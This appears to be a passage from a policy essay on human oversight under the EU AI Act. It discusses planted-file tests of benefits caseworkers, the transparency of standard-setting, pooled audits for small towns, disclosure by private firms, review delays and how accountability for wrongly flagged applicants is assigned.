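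This division of labour suits standards bodies, whose engineers know how to design a test but have no mandate to decide how many honest people a city may investigate. It also makes a single figure comparable between cities. If one city's caseworkers catch 40 percent of the planted files and another's catch 70 percent of the same set, the first city should explain why its rate is lower.

The proposal fits awkwardly with a standard written for providers, because the software company does not know how the city's caseworkers perform. The standard could require the company to make software that supports the test, by inserting planted flags and recording the answers, and to tell the city in the instructions to run it. A supplier's manual probably cannot oblige a public authority to publish its staff's results, so that duty would be better set by lawmakers or in the Commission's guidelines.

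Caseworkers might also learn to recognise the planted files, and a city might prefer easy ones. An outside body should therefore write the files and replace them often. The office should publish results only for the whole team, because naming caseworkers would expose them to the blame that Elish describes.

Even a disclosure standard involves choices that affect the public, such as which errors count. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the drafters' affiliations, the minutes of their meetings and the names of any consultants' clients. It argued that harmonised standards count as part of EU law, so the people they affect should be able to see who writes them.

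The European Commission replied that standard-setting is "a private, independently operating activity". Seven of its officials observe the AI committee's work and advise on the law, but they have no vote and do not draft. The Commission reviews each finished standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can still object after it appears in the Official Journal. The Commission also said it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and meets the Act's requirements.

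These safeguards work best where the Act gives a clear answer. It gives none for "effectively overseen", a phrase that a dozen different catch rates could match. One heading in the draft on human oversight covers limits on the risk that remains after a deployer's own measures. How much risk should remain is a political choice, even if the content is called technical. Ordinary residents would also have to pay DIN at least €105.20 to read the draft.

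On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standards process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency would help outsiders object in time, though it would not give them a vote. The Weizenbaum Institute also wants independent outside audits of high-risk systems. These would catch companies that do not comply with a standard, but an auditor who correctly applies a weak standard will still approve a weak system.

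### Small offices, private firms, delay and blame

A small town may reasonably object that it lacks the resources for any of this. Suppose it has 200 flags a year, 10 of them wrong. A second caseworker would need only 50 hours a year, but the town may have just one person who understands sickness benefit. Its real files would also include too few wrong flags to measure her performance reliably. If she catches four of the ten, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

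Towns can solve much of this together. Twenty of them would have a combined 4,000 flags, including 200 wrong ones, which is enough to reveal patterns, and their caseworkers could read each other's files. They would need a legal basis for sharing personal data, and secure software. All twenty could use the same set of planted files. They could also run a joint trial before adoption, perhaps in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the testing of new AI systems. Each member state should have at least one sandbox running by August 2027, according to the European Parliament's research service.

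Article 26(2) contains no exception for small deployers, and an applicant in a small town loses just as much money as one in a city. A town with 200 flags can do without an audit unit, but it still needs one outsider to read some of its files. If it cannot arrange that, it should consider whether it needs an AI system to screen 200 applications. It should also be wary of adapting the software, because the European Commission's draft guidelines warn that a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties.

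McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that oversight should "cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". Planted flags and small audits fit that description, but assigning a second caseworker to every file doubles the cost of review. The harm this prevents would fall mostly on applicants, so the savings may never appear in the office's budget.

Private firms have a stronger objection to publication than to checking. A recruitment company can have two people assess a sample of rejected candidates at much the same cost per file as a city. But if it publishes that its staff miss 60 percent of the system's errors, competitors may use the figure against it without publishing their own. A rule that binds every firm in the sector would remove much of this disadvantage. Without such a rule, firms could report to the regulator in confidence, and the regulator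 could publish figures for the whole sector. Requiring approval before use would be a heavier burden. A regulator could take the council's place, but some firms could still wait months for permission to use fairly harmless software.

Delay is a serious objection to a second review in an office that holds people's money. The review adds little waiting time if the office hires enough people for two caseworkers to read each file in parallel. Suppose instead that a second caseworker reads the confirmed files afterwards, adding a week. The 300 honest applicants whose files she reads wait 300 extra weeks in total. If she corrects 60 errors and an investigation takes eight weeks, she saves those 60 people 480 weeks in total. If investigations took less than five weeks, her review would add more waiting time for honest applicants than it saved.

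The office could also limit the delay by letting a hold expire after ten working days unless a caseworker has confirmed the flag. Some fraudsters would then get paid, and the office would have to recover the money later, which the Dutch childcare benefits affair shows must be done carefully. Still, the backlog currently burdens only applicants, and an expiry date would shift some of that burden to the office.

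The last objection is that committees spread blame so widely that nobody is held responsible. The design can limit this if caseworkers never meet as a committee. Each caseworker records a verdict and reasons under their own name, a named manager is accountable for the caseload, and the head of the audit unit is accountable for reopening bad cases. When an honest applicant is investigated, the records should show whether the caseworker ignored the evidence despite having fifteen minutes, or never saw it because they had only four.

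Sometimes the records will show that everyone did their job properly. In the example, two conscientious caseworkers still send 180 honest people to the fraud investigators every year. It would be wrong to punish either of them, and just as wrong to tell the applicants that nobody is responsible. The city chose the system and accepted its error rate, so it should apologise to the applicants, pay the arrears and compensate them for what the delay cost.
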